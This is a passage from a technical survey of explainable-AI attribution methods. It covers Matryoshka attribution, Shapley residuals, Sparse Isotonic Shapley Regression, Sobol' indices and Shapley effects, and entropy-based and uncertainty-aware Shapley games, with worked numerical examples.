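where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $c_k$ is whatever number makes the mask sum to $k$. The algorithm then changes the scores in the direction that raises the payoff. With scores of 2, 0 and −2, for example, the mask is about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04 for a budget of 1, and 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29 for a budget of 2. A larger budget raises every value, so the selections nest inside one another like Russian dolls. One set of scores therefore has to work for every budget, which makes the training objective a smoothed version of the inclusion AUC.

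Matryoshka attribution isn't complete. Adding the same number to every score changes $c_k$ by the opposite amount and leaves the mask unchanged, so the sum of the scores has no connection to the change in the output.

Arora and colleagues also prove that the method isn't "linear", by which Bilodeau and colleagues mean separable. If a model has only one component, that component's mask value must equal the budget, whatever its score. Changing the score doesn't affect the payoff, so the score stays at zero. If the method were separable, every component would then have to score zero in any model without interactions.

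This proof doesn't show that the method is non-linear in the model. After one step of plain gradient descent, the expected scores are approximately a form of integrated gradients that gives more weight to the middle of the path and subtracts the average score from each component's score. These scores are linear in the model, yet they fail separability for the same reason. With further training, as in TreeGrad-Ranker, the scores stop being linear in the model because the updates depend on how close each mask value has come to 0 or 1. Doubling the model's output then no longer doubles the scores.

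Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorem doesn't apply to the method because it is neither complete nor separable. A stronger advantage, which Arora and colleagues also point out, is that the user can choose the training objective to fit the task, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommended.

Matryoshka attribution scored 5.6 for ranking the connections between components on the leaderboard of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which uses secret test data, and the runner-up scored 1.95. The benchmark keeps the top-ranked components or connections, replaces the rest, and measures how much of the full model's logit difference remains. The score is the area under the curve when this measurement is plotted against the share kept, from 0.1% to 100%.

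This metric is very close to what the method maximises in training, and a high value doesn't always mean a faithful account of the model. Keeping every part gives 1 by definition, so an area of 5.6 means that the selected parts produce, on average, several times the full model's logit difference. Leaving out parts that suppress the answer helps find what promotes it, but the selection doesn't reproduce the model's behaviour.

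Arora and colleagues themselves raise two objections to the metric. Very high values at some sizes can hide poor ones at others. The area also depends mostly on large selections, since those that keep 20% or more of the model account for four-fifths of it. Even a random ranking scores about 0.25, only because the value rises to 1 as the share kept goes from half to all of the model.

The paper therefore proposes a second metric, compactness, which measures how often the selected parts still score the right answer higher and gives small selections much more weight. On this metric, Matryoshka attribution largely loses its lead over integrated gradients, and is ahead for some kinds of component and slightly behind for others. Drawing small budgets more often during training puts it ahead of integrated gradients, but lowers its score on the benchmark's own metric.

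## Transforming the payoff to restore additivity

Methods built to rank features still return one number per feature. Some critics object to using a single number because, when features interact, a feature's effect depends on the others, and one score may describe it badly.

### Equal scores for unequal features

Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model that multiplies its features,

$$f(x) = x_1x_2\cdots x_d$$

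where the features vary independently and each has mean 0. When a feature is missing, the prediction game averages over its values, which multiplies the payoff by 0. The payoff is therefore 0 for every coalition except the full set, where it is $f(x)$. Only the last feature to join adds anything, and each feature comes last in $1/d$ of the orders, so every Shapley value is $f(x)/d$, whatever the feature's own value.

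With three features at 10, 1 and 0.1, the output is their product, 1, and each feature gets a score of 1/3. But raising each feature separately by 0.1 would raise the output by 0.01, 0.1 and 1 respectively.

Kumar and colleagues blame the additivity axiom, which a game theory textbook they quote calls "mathematically convenient", although they accept that additive models seem to need it. In the product, however, the scores are equal because of symmetry, not additivity. The prediction game doesn't preserve the difference between the features, so they are interchangeable in it, and any method that satisfies symmetry must score them equally, whether it is linear or not.

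*Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) measures what the scores leave out. It compares the models $x_1 + x_2 + x_3$ and $x_1 + 2x_2x_3$. If the features are independent with mean 0, every Shapley value at (1, 1, 1) is 1 in both models. Yet raising $x_2$ by 1 from that point raises the first model's output by 1 and the second's by 2.

Their remedy is to report a residual alongside each score. The residual is based on splitting a game into one component game per feature, and it compares the feature's marginal contributions with the changes in its component. In the running example, $x_1$ contributes 2 alone and 3 after $x_2$, while its component rises by 2.25 and 2.75, a gap of 0.25 in each case. The component also changes by 0.25 in absolute value whenever $x_2$ joins, although a game that belonged to $x_1$ alone wouldn't change. These four gaps of 0.25 give a residual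 of length 0.5. A feature that adds the same amount to every coalition has a residual of zero.

The length of the residuals indicates an interaction but not its direction. The residuals also have length 0.5 for $3x_1 + 2x_2 - x_1x_2$, where the features overlap instead of reinforcing each other.

Such cases occur in trained models too. Kumar and colleagues trained a small decision tree to predict whether an office is occupied from the light level and the hour. Its average prediction is 0.24. For one input, fixing the light level first raises the average to 0.40, but fixing it after the hour lowers the average from 0.25 to 0.01. The light level's Shapley value is the average of +0.16 and −0.24, or −0.04, so someone who saw only that score might conclude that light hardly mattered.

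### Should importance add up?

Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, doubt that importance should be additive, especially when features interact. They question efficiency rather than linearity. They prefer LOCO (leave out covariates), the increase in a model's prediction error after dropping a feature and refitting the model.

LOCO scores need not sum to any fixed total. Suppose the outcome is $x_1x_2$, and the features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Each feature is useless for prediction without the other, so each has a LOCO score of 1, although the outcome's variance is only 1. With prediction error as the payoff, the Shapley values are 0.5 each. Both answers are reasonable. Removing either feature makes the other useless, but a user who wants to divide the variance between the features needs scores that sum to 1.

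LOCO has its own weakness, as Verdinelli and Wasserman acknowledge. If two features are exact copies, dropping either one doesn't make predictions worse, so both score zero even if they are the only useful features.

*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) repeats the objection that efficiency imposes an unwanted "additivity constraint", citing Kumar and colleagues. But the axiom Kumar and colleagues criticise is about adding games, which is separate from efficiency.

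### Learning a scale on which payoffs add

One can keep additive explanations by looking for a scale on which the payoffs add. *Beyond Additivity* (Jialai She, 2025) proposes a method for this, Sparse Isotonic Shapley Regression (SISR). SISR explains a model's overall performance, not single predictions, so $v(S)$ might be the $R^2$ of a regression that uses only the features in $S$. The method needs $v(\emptyset) = 0$, which a user can arrange by subtracting the empty coalition's payoff from every payoff.

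SISR starts from the least-squares fit that yields Shapley values:

$$\min_{\beta}\ \sum_{S} w(S)\Big[v(S)-\sum_{i\in S}\beta_i\Big]^2,\qquad w(S)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

The empty and full coalitions get infinite weight. Among the rest, very small and very large coalitions get the most weight. With 10 features, a one-feature coalition gets 70 times the weight of a five-feature coalition.

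To this problem SISR adds an increasing function $T$, which it learns from the payoffs:

$$\min_{\beta,\,T}\ \sum_{S} w(S)\Big[T(v(S))-\sum_{i\in S}T(\beta_i)\Big]^2$$

The function must satisfy $T(0) = 0$. The squares of the transformed scores $T(\beta_i)$ must sum to 1, since otherwise setting everything to zero would give a perfect fit. At most $s$ scores can be nonzero, so a user can ask for, say, the six features that matter. In the method's name, "sparse" refers to this limit and "isotonic" means order-preserving.

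Suppose two features have payoffs of 3 and 4 alone and 5 together. The first contributes 3 alone and 1 after the second, and the second contributes 4 alone and 2 after the first, so the Shapley values are 2 and 3. If $T(x) = x^2$, the transformed payoffs are 9, 16 and 25. These are additive, since 9 + 16 = 25, and taking square roots gives scores of 3 and 4.

Whenever an increasing $T$ fits the payoffs exactly, $T(\beta_i) = T(v(\{i\}))$, so each score on the original scale is just the payoff of the feature alone, which can be found with one evaluation and no regression. The transformed scores add information, but with two features the payoffs don't determine them. Squaring gives a ratio of 9 to 16, while a function with $T(3) = 1$, $T(4) = 10$ and $T(5) = 11$ fits equally well and gives 1 to 10.

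SISR isn't linear in the game, because it learns a new $T$ for each set of payoffs. Its scores also aren't complete on the original scale, where 3 and 4 sum to 7 but the payoff is 5.

### The two updates

The algorithm alternates between updating the scores and updating the transformation. With $T$ fixed, it moves the transformed scores a small step in the direction that reduces the error, keeps the $s$ largest in absolute value, sets the others to zero and rescales the result so its squares sum to 1. It repeats this until the scores converge.

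With the scores fixed, the algorithm orders the coalitions by payoff and adds up the transformed scores in each one. These sums become the new values of $T$, except where they fall as the payoff rises. There, it replaces the neighbouring values with their weighted average. For example, sums of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4 with equal weights become 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5.

The "global convergence guarantees" in the abstract refer to a theorem about the score updates with $T$ held fixed. It shows that the error never rises, whatever the starting point, if the steps are small enough. The update of $T$ can't raise the error either, because it finds the best increasing fit to the current scores. But the algorithm can still settle on a poor solution, so "global" doesn't mean that it finds the best possible fit. The limit on the number of nonzero scores makes a poor solution more likely.

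In slides for a talk on the method, also titled *Beyond Additivity*, She lists other limitations. The algorithm uses every coalition, so it is impractical for more than about 25 features (33.6 million coalitions) without approximation. Extreme payoffs can distort the fit, and the scores come without error bars.

### The winner-takes-all payoff

In some games, a coalition earns only what its best member would earn alone. *Shapley values for feature selection* (2021) uses such a "taxicab" payoff to question the use of Shapley values for choosing features. If three players are worth 10, 7 and 3 alone, their Shapley values are 6, 3 and 1. All three share the first 3 units equally, the top two split the next 4, and the best player gets the last 3. Adding the other two players to a coalition that contains the best player doesn't raise its payoff, yet they receive 4 of the 10 units.

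SISR can approximate this payoff with $T(x) = x^d$, which implies

$$v(S)=\Big(\sum_{i\in S}\beta_i^{\,d}\Big)^{1/d}$$

For scores of 10, 7 and 3, the full coalition's payoff is 20 when $d = 1$, 12.6 when $d = 2$ and 10.03 when $d = 10$. As $d$ grows, the payoff approaches the largest score.

No strictly increasing $T$ reaches this limit, because an exact fit would require $T(10) = T(10) + T(7)$, and so $T(7) = 0$. But the algorithm allows $T$ to be flat in places, and a $T$ that is zero up to 7 fits the game perfectly. This $T$ gives the best player all the credit and doesn't distinguish between the other two.

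The choice of scale changes the explanation. With $d = 10$, the scores on the original scale are 10, 7 and 3, but on the transformed scale the best player has 97% of the total and the second has almost all of the rest. The charts for real data use transformed scores.

In a simulation with 20 players worth 1 to 20, She found an almost perfect correlation between the estimated scores and the transformed true values. This test is easy to pass, because a fit that gave all the credit to the best player would also have a perfect correlation.

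### Simulations

Six further simulations test whether SISR recovers a known transformation, such as a square root, a logarithm or an exponential. Each has 10 features, and each feature's transformed score is twice the previous feature's, so every coalition has a different total. The estimated curves closely follow the true ones, even with random variation in the payoffs.

However, the random payoffs were always sorted into the same order as the true totals. Apart from its starting values, SISR uses only the order of the payoffs, so the randomness couldn't distort its fitting steps. The order also doesn't determine the scores, because scores that triple from one feature to the next put the coalitions in the same order and fit perfectly too. The good match must therefore depend partly on the starting values, which are the payoffs multiplied by a constant.

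A harder set of simulations adds noise that can change the order. Three features have equal transformed scores and the others have none. SISR may select up to one and a half times the correct number of features. In the table, "found" is the share of the three real features that SISR selected, averaged over 100 runs. "Alignment" compares the estimated scores with the true ones, and 100 is a perfect match.

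| Noise level | Alignment, 10 features | Found, 10 features | Alignment, 25 features | Found, 25 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 99.6 | 100% | 87.9 | 100% |
| 0.05 | 97.9 | 100% | 65.5 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 88.7 | 98.7% | 60.6 | 90.7% |
| 0.2 | 66.2 | 80.7% | 52.1 | 62.0% |

SISR is much better at finding the right features than at scoring them. With 25 features and a noise level of 0.05, it found the right three every time, but its alignment was only 65.5. Giving equal scores to any five features that included the right three would have produced an alignment of 77.

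### Correlated and irrelevant features

She also reports that $R^2$, a standard payoff, often isn't additive. In simulated regressions with 15 features, the learned transformation curved more sharply as the correlation between features increased. When few features were relevant, the transformation broke into segments with different slopes, even when the features were independent.

Suppose, for example, that the outcome equals $x_1$, and $x_2$ has a correlation of 0.6 with $x_1$ but no effect of its own. The $R^2$ is 1 with $x_1$, 0.36 with $x_2$ and 1 with both, so the Shapley values are 0.82 for $x_1$ and 0.18 for $x_2$. SISR can fit these payoffs perfectly by making $T$ flat from 0 to 0.36, which gives $x_2$ a score of zero.

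This result fits the criterion of Reyero Lobo and colleagues, who want a feature to score zero exactly when it adds no information about the outcome beyond what the other features provide. But $T$ produces it by assigning no value to an $R^2$ of 0.36, which would be useful to someone who could measure only $x_2$.

When features are independent, the breaks in additivity probably come from sampling noise instead. In a large sample, $R^2$ is exactly additive for a linear model with independent features. In a small sample, an irrelevant feature raises $R^2$ slightly by chance, and $T$ can flatten these increases. That would be a useful correction for noise, but it isn't evidence that the underlying payoff is non-additive.

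On a prostate cancer dataset with eight predictors of tumour volume, Shapley values and SISR both gave most of the credit to the same two measurements. They differed on seminal vesicle invasion, which ranked third by Shapley value, with more than 10% of the total, but received almost nothing from SISR. Stepwise selection also dropped this feature, and its p-value in the full regression was 0.6.

These checks test whether the feature adds anything once the other seven are in the model. A Shapley value also counts what the feature contributes without them, so her conclusion that the Shapley value was wrong doesn't follow. Someone who wants to know what the feature adds to the other seven can use LOCO, which needs a single refit.

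### Stability across payoffs

The remaining experiments explain one model using two payoffs from SAGE, a method that measures how much a model's loss increases when some features are unavailable. The second payoff is always an exponential transformation of the first.

| Data | Model | First payoff | What happened to the Shapley values under the second payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | XGBoost, 13 features | negative mean squared error | distance to employment centres rose from minor to first; several features turned negative |
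| German credit risk | CatBoost, 20 features | negative cross-entropy | a negative score for length of residence grew almost fourfold |
| Diabetes diagnoses | XGBoost, 8 features | negative cross-entropy | many features scored nearly as high as glucose; number of pregnancies turned negative |

The SISR scores barely changed in all three. This follows largely from the method's design, because an increasing transformation preserves the order of the payoffs and so leaves the optimisation problem unchanged. The experiments do show that the algorithm reaches similar answers from different starting values, which the convergence theorem doesn't guarantee.

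Whether stability is desirable depends on why the payoff changed. The second payoff for the house prices is $\exp(-c \cdot \mathrm{MSE})$, where $c$ is 50 divided by the largest error of any coalition. Raising a coalition's error by a tenth of that maximum divides its payoff by about 148, so the attributions depend almost entirely on a few of the most accurate coalitions. If someone chose this scale only for convenience, ignoring it is sensible. But the credit experiment uses its second payoff to represent a strongly risk-averse user, who cares about the sizes of the payoffs, and SISR discards those sizes.

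The house-price result also suggests that a distorted scale was not the whole problem. If an increasing $T$ fits exactly, the game belongs to Wang and colleagues' favourable class, where the payoff is an increasing function of a sum with one fixed weight per feature. A feature with a larger weight adds more to every coalition, so Shapley values and SISR must rank any two features with different weights in the same order. Changing the scale alone therefore couldn't have moved distance to employment centres from a minor position to first. The features must interact in a way that no rescaling removes, and SISR treats that interaction as error.

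### Distortion or interaction

The Shapley value exists for every game, with or without interactions. It therefore doesn't require payoffs to be additive or normally distributed around the sums of the scores, although according to She, the Shapley framework "implicitly assumes" both. Verdinelli and Wasserman more accurately describe the scores as an additive approximation to the payoffs. The approximation may be poor, as the residuals show, but that doesn't violate any axiom.

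SISR can't remove every interaction either. Suppose two features each have a payoff of 0 alone and a payoff of 1 together. Since $T(0) = 0$, both transformed scores must be 0, so additivity requires $T(1) = 0$, and $T$ isn't increasing. The paper's version of the algorithm constrains only coalitions with different payoffs, so it could give each feature a positive score by assigning different transformed values to equal payoffs, but $T$ would then no longer be a function of the payoff.

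This unfittable game is Kumar and colleagues' two-feature product, so the transformation doesn't help with the example that best supports the complaint. Their occupancy example can't be fitted either. Relative to the average prediction, the payoff is 0.16 for the light level, 0.01 for the hour and −0.23 for the two together. An increasing $T$ with $T(0) = 0$ would have to give both features positive scores with a negative sum, which is impossible.

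She replies that much apparent interaction comes from the way people construct payoffs. For example, $T(x) = \log(1 + x)$ makes the payoffs 2, 1 and 5 additive, because $\log 3 + \log 2 = \log 6$. But the model $2x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2$ produces the same payoffs with an interaction worth 2 units, and we can't tell from the payoffs alone which description is right. She suggests adding interaction terms on the transformed scale, which would require another rule for dividing the explanation between $T$ and the interactions.

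Knowledge from outside the game can determine which transformation to use. For example, someone who knows that a classifier adds up evidence in log-odds can explain the log-odds directly with ordinary Shapley values, which also work for single predictions.

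## Attributing variance and uncertainty instead of the prediction

SISR rescales existing payoffs, but a user can instead choose different payoffs and keep the Shapley formula. Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, describe an attribution method as three choices: which behaviour of the model to explain, how to remove features, and how to combine the results into scores. The Shapley formula covers only the last choice. If the behaviour to explain is the output's variance or entropy, the scores are still linear in the game but not in the model.

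Attributing variance also requires specifying what varies. The inputs can vary from case to case. The outcome can vary for one fixed input if the features don't fully determine it. The model itself can vary if many models fit the training data about equally well.

### Sobol' indices

Global sensitivity analysis studies how uncertainty about the inputs of a computer model, such as an engineering simulation, affects its output. It starts from a decomposition known as functional ANOVA (analysis of variance):

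$$f(x) = f_\emptyset + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j) + \dots$$

Here $f_\emptyset$ is the average output, $f_i$ is the change in that average when we learn $x_i$, and $f_{ij}$ is the change from learning $x_i$ and $x_j$ together beyond their separate effects. If the features are independent, these terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the output.

When each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the running example, $2x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$, becomes

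$$1.75 + 2.5(x_1 - 0.5) + 1.5(x_2 - 0.5) + (x_1 - 0.5)(x_2 - 0.5)$$

The variances of the last three terms are 1.5625, 0.5625 and 0.0625, which sum to 2.1875. The interaction accounts for only 3% of the variance, because most of the product's effect is in the features' separate terms.

Ilya Sobol' proposed two indices for a feature. The first-order index counts only the variance of the feature's own term, while the total index counts the variance of every term that includes the feature. In the example, the first-order indices are 71% and 26% of the variance, and the total indices are 74% and 29%. Song, Nelson and Staum note in *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2016) that neither kind has to sum to the total variance. For the product of two independent features with mean 0, both first-order indices are 0% and both total indices are 100%.

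### Shapley effects

In 2014 the statistician Art Owen proposed using the Shapley value instead. The payoff is the variance that the features in $S$ explain:

$$v(S) = \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S]\big)$$

The resulting scores are the Shapley effects. Owen proved that when features are independent, Shapley effects split each term's variance equally among its features. Each feature's Shapley effect therefore lies between its two Sobol' indices, as Owen and Prieur (2016) note in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*.

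The prediction game splits the same terms equally, but uses their values at one input instead of their variances. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, prove this correspondence for independent features. In the running example:

| | Value at (1, 1) | Variance over all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Term for $x_1$ | 1.25 | 1.5625 |
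| Term for $x_2$ | 0.75 | 0.5625 |
| Term for the pair | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| Shapley score of $x_1$ | 1.375 | 1.594 |
| Shapley score of $x_2$ | 0.875 | 0.594 |

The scores in the first column are linear in the model, but those in the second aren't.

Shapley effects are also averages of the scores from the variance game, which VARSHAP applies near a single input. A Shapley effect can therefore hide large differences between individual cases. For $x_1$, the variance game gives 1.72 at (1, 1), 1.47 at (0, 0), 1.09 at (1, 0) and 2.09 at (0, 1), which average 1.59.

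Attributing variance can also hide interactions, as Rabitti and Borgonovo point out in *A Shapley–Owen Index for Interaction Quantification*. If two independent features have mean 0 and variance 1, each gets 50% of the variance in both $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1x_2$.

### Correlated features

The ANOVA terms are generally correlated when the features are, so their variances no longer sum to the variance of the prediction. Statisticians have extended the decomposition to dependent features, but Owen and Prieur object that the extension rules out many ordinary distributions and can give a feature negative importance. A feature that has no effect on the prediction would then rank above one that does.

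Shapley effects avoid both problems. They are never negative, because learning another feature can't reduce the explained variance. They also exist when some combinations of values are impossible. In Owen and Prieur's example, a model predicts a sea turtle's weight from whether it is male and whether it is carrying eggs, which can't both be true.

The output of $3x_1 - 2x_2$ has a variance of 3.4 when the features are Gaussian with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. Delbianco and Tohmé's game gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ scores of 4.2 and −0.8, but their Shapley effects are 2.6 and 0.8. $x_1$ explains 1.96 of the variance on its own and adds 3.24 when it comes after $x_2$, and its Shapley effect is the average of the two.

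As with $R^2$, the drawback is that a feature the model ignores can get credit if it is correlated with one the model uses. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss and Prieur, 2017) shows that for the model $f = x_1$, the Shapley effect of $x_2$ is $\rho^2/2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between $x_1$ and $x_2$. With a correlation of 0.8, $x_2$ gets credit for 32% of the variance.

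*Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2022) offers an alternative that gives such features zero. With two features, this method divides the variance in proportion to their total Sobol' indices. The indices are 0.36 and 0 for $f = x_1$, so $x_1$ gets all the variance. For $3x_1 - 2x_2$ they are 3.24 and 1.44, and the scores are 2.35 and 1.05. *Shapley effects and proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2023) recommends using both methods together. The proportional rule isn't linear even in the game, because it divides by a sum of payoffs.

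Iooss and Prieur suggest that a Shapley effect near zero means a feature contributes little, even through interactions or correlations with other features. That inference can fail when many features carry the same information. Features that determine one another get equal Shapley effects, so if the only useful feature appears as 100 exact copies, each copy gets 1% of the variance, even though any one of them explains the output completely.

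Correlation also makes Sobol' indices unreliable as bounds on the Shapley effect. In Iooss and Prieur's model $x_1 + x_2x_3$, suppose every feature has variance 1 and $x_1$ and $x_3$ have a correlation of 0.7. The Shapley effect of $x_3$ is then 29%, above both its first-order index (24.5%) and its total index (25.5%).

Estimating Shapley effects takes many runs of the model, so engineers often replace a slow simulation with a fast approximation. Iooss and Prieur tested this on a function with three inputs. An approximation fitted to 200 runs, with a predictive score of 0.98 out of 1, gave accurate Shapley effects. The estimates got worse quickly as the number of runs fell to 100 and then 50, which lowered the score to 0.88 and 0.78.

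### Entropy games for one outcome

Shapley effects explain why a model's output differs between inputs, but not why the model is less certain about one case than another. In *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values*, Watson, O'Hara and colleagues (2023) give the example of an outcome that is Gaussian with mean $X$ and standard deviation $Z$, where $X$ and $Z$ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The best prediction is $X$, so the prediction game gives $Z$ a score of zero, even though $Z$ determines how far the outcome is likely to be from the prediction.

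Watson and colleagues measure uncertainty with entropy, the average of $-\log p$ over the possible outcomes. With natural logarithms, a fair coin has an entropy of 0.69 and a coin that lands heads 99% of the time has an entropy of 0.06. In the game they use for their experiments, the payoff is

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[h(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big]$$

where $h(x)$ is the entropy of the model's predicted distribution at $x$. This is the ordinary prediction game with $h$ in place of the model's output, so existing SHAP software can compute the scores. They are linear in $h$, but $h$ isn't linear in the model's probabilities.

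In the Gaussian example, $Z$ gets a score of $\log z + 1$, which is 0.89 at $z = 0.9$ and −1.30 at $z = 0.1$, and $X$ gets zero. Watson and colleagues also define a game whose payoff is the entropy of the outcome given only the features in $S$. In that game $X$ gets credit too, because knowing it narrows down the outcome. This version measures how informative each feature is about the outcome, but it requires the outcome's distribution given every subset of the features. The practical version, which gives $X$ zero, explains why the model is more or less certain than usual.

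Because linearity fails here, averaging the attribution scores for the entropy of each model in an ensemble misses the disagreement between the models. Suppose two classifiers give a case probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Each has an entropy of 0.33, but their average probability is 0.5, which has an entropy of 0.69. The difference of 0.37 comes from their disagreement, and researchers use it to measure epistemic uncertainty (uncertainty about the model). The average of the two entropies measures aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness in the outcome itself. The attribution scores are still linear in $h$, so one can explain the two kinds of uncertainty separately and add the results.

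The clearest of Watson and colleagues' experiments used simulated data with ten features. Five determined the average outcome and the other five its variance. The researchers trained one model to predict the outcome and another to predict the size of the first model's errors. In each model, the scores of the five irrelevant features clustered around zero. When the researchers deleted half of the data at random, the scores still ranked the features that affected the variance above the others 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

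In another test, they added noise to one feature in each of four medical and sensor datasets, and that feature received large positive or negative scores. Their results on handwritten digits and film reviews are harder to judge because there was no correct answer to compare the explanations with. The explanations did look sensible. In one, the small lower loop of an 8 raised uncertainty about whether it was a 3.

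### Several outcomes at once

A forecast often covers several related outcomes, such as electricity demand in each hour of a day. *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* defines three games for this case. The marginal game explains the entropy of each outcome separately. The sequential game explains the entropy that remains in each outcome once the earlier ones are known. The joint game explains the entropy of the whole forecast, and its scores are the sums of the sequential scores.

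Suppose demand in each of two hours is Gaussian with variance 1. One feature sets the correlation between the two hours to 0 or 0.9 with equal probability and has no other effect. Its marginal scores are zero because it doesn't change how predictable either hour is on its own. When the correlation is 0.9, the joint entropy is 0.83 lower than when it is 0, so the feature's joint score is −0.42. The sequential game assigns all of this score to the second hour. The paper also reports the sum of the marginal scores minus the joint score, here +0.42, as the feature's effect on the dependence between outcomes.

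Risk can rise even when joint entropy falls. In this example, the higher correlation raises the variance of total demand from 2 to 3.8, so someone who has to supply both hours from the same reserve faces more risk.

The paper tested the games on a simulated forecast with four outcomes and four features. A feature that affected only the average forecast scored zero in every game. A feature that affected only the correlations scored zero in the marginal game but had the largest negative score in the sequential game. In a model of bike rentals over eight two-hour blocks, the temperature at 6 a.m. on one weekend day reduced the uncertainty of the whole forecast but strengthened the dependence between blocks.

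A third experiment compared two electricity forecasters, DeepAR and Chronos, with average errors of 0.127 and 0.13. Dependence between hours made up a much larger share of the scores for Chronos than for DeepAR. The paper presents this share as a measure of how much joint structure a forecaster has learned. But two ways of estimating the share gave substantially different results for Chronos, and a large share doesn't show that the learned dependence is correct.

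### Uncertain attributions

In all of these games, the scores are ordinary numbers that explain the uncertainty. A user may instead want to know how far to trust the scores. *Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes* (Mohammadi, Muandet and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "explaining the uncertainty" from "explaining the uncertain".

Chau, Muandet and Sejdinovic (2023), in *Explaining the Uncertain*, study this problem for Gaussian processes, models that return a probability distribution over functions instead of one fitted function. The function's values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. The payoffs of the prediction game are averages of these values, so they are jointly Gaussian as well. The Shapley formula takes weighted sums of payoffs. If $v$ lists the payoffs and the matrix $A$ holds the weights, the scores are

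$$\phi = Av \sim \mathcal{N}\big(A\,\mathbb{E}[v],\; A\,\mathrm{Cov}(v)\,A^\top\big)$$

Both steps depend on linearity. With a variance payoff, or with a non-linear rule such as the 5-norm or the least core, the scores would generally not be Gaussian, so one would have to draw many functions from the model and explain each.

Suppose the coefficients 2, 1 and 1 in the running example are only estimates, and the true coefficients are independent and Gaussian around these values, with variances of 0.25, 0.25 and 1. With a zero baseline, the scores at (1, 1) still average 2.5 and 1.5. Each score has a variance of 0.5, and their covariance is 0.25 because both scores share the uncertain interaction. The interaction cancels when we subtract one score from the other, so the probability that $x_1$ has the higher score is 92%. Ignoring the covariance would give 84%.

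The variances of the two scores don't attribute the prediction's variance, because they sum to only 1 and the prediction's variance is 1.5. A game that assigns each set of features the variance of its uncertain payoff has Shapley values of 0.75 and 0.75, which sum to 1.5. Chau and colleagues prove that the two calculations generally give different results.

Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects*, explain the output of each network in an ensemble and compute the covariance matrix of the explanations. If each explanation sums to its network's output, the entries of the matrix sum to the variance of the ensemble's predictions. In the example, the matrix has 0.5 twice on the diagonal and 0.25 twice off it, for a total of 1.5. The diagonal entries show how uncertain each feature's score is, and adding the covariance in the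 same row gives that feature's share of the prediction's variance, 0.75. These shares equal the Shapley values of the variance payoffs here because the coefficients are independent, but in general the two can differ.

Bley and colleagues report that their method explained predictive uncertainty more faithfully than standard attribution methods applied directly to the ensemble's variance. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) uses only the diagonal as its attribution of uncertainty. In the example, that would leave out a third of the variance.

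### Exact scores in quadratic time

The matrix $A$ has a column for every subset of features, so the formula for uncertain scores becomes impractical as the number of features grows. Mohammadi and colleagues avoid listing the subsets by using Gaussian processes that are sums of ANOVA terms. These terms are the Harsanyi dividends of the game, so the scores can be computed directly from them.

There are still exponentially many terms, but each group's contribution is built from a product of one-feature quantities, scaled by the same factor for all groups of the same size. The algorithm therefore needs only the sum of these products for each size, which it can compute from sums of powers. For example, the three pairwise products of 2, 3 and 4 sum to 26, which is half of $(2 + 3 + 4)^2 - (2^2 + 3^2 + 4^2)$. According to Mohammadi and colleagues, the computation time grows with the square of the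 number of features.

With 22 features, the algorithm took 0.62 seconds per explanation, while a direct calculation of the average scores alone took over 2,600 seconds. With 25 features, the direct calculation didn't finish within five hours, but the algorithm handled 100 features in a few seconds. The scores are exact only for this class of model.

For one building in a dataset on energy use, two features had similar average scores, but one score was much more uncertain. Mohammadi and colleagues also estimate the probability that one feature's score is larger in absolute value than another's. The absolute value isn't a linear function, so they estimate this probability by sampling 1,000 sets of scores from the joint distribution.

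They give a second algorithm that computes Shapley effects for the same models. The average score for a prediction is linear in the weights $\alpha$ that the model learns from the data, with the form $\ell_i^\top\alpha$. The Shapley effect is quadratic in those weights, with the form $\alpha^\top M_i\,\alpha$. Neither $\ell_i$ nor $M_i$ depends on $\alpha$.

Sarpong and Commey regard a principled treatment of uncertain attributions outside Gaussian processes as an open problem. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) reports a range for each score instead of a distribution. In random forests, the ranges tended to be wider when the prediction was less certain, with similar probabilities for the two most likely classes.

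### Four questions about one model

Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti (2024) warn that the freedom to choose a payoff makes it easy to lose sight of what the analyst wants to know. Consider a model that predicts an outcome with mean

$$3x_1 + 2x_2 + wx_3$$

and noise with standard deviation $e^{x_4}$. The features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The coefficient $w$ has an estimate of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. At the input (0, 1, 1, 1), each question points to a different feature:

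| Question | Score | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | $x_4$ | Linear in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What drove this prediction? | Shapley value, prediction game | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| What is the output sensitive to? | Shapley effect | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Why is the outcome noisier than usual here? | Shapley value, entropy of the noise | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | No |
| Which score is uncertain? | Standard deviation of the prediction score | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | The underlying scores are |

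The first two rows use the estimate of 0 for $w$. The answers also lead to different actions. More training data would make the estimate of $w$ more precise and the score of $x_3$ more certain, but it wouldn't reduce the noise. To reduce the noise, the user would have to find a new feature that predicts some of what now looks random.

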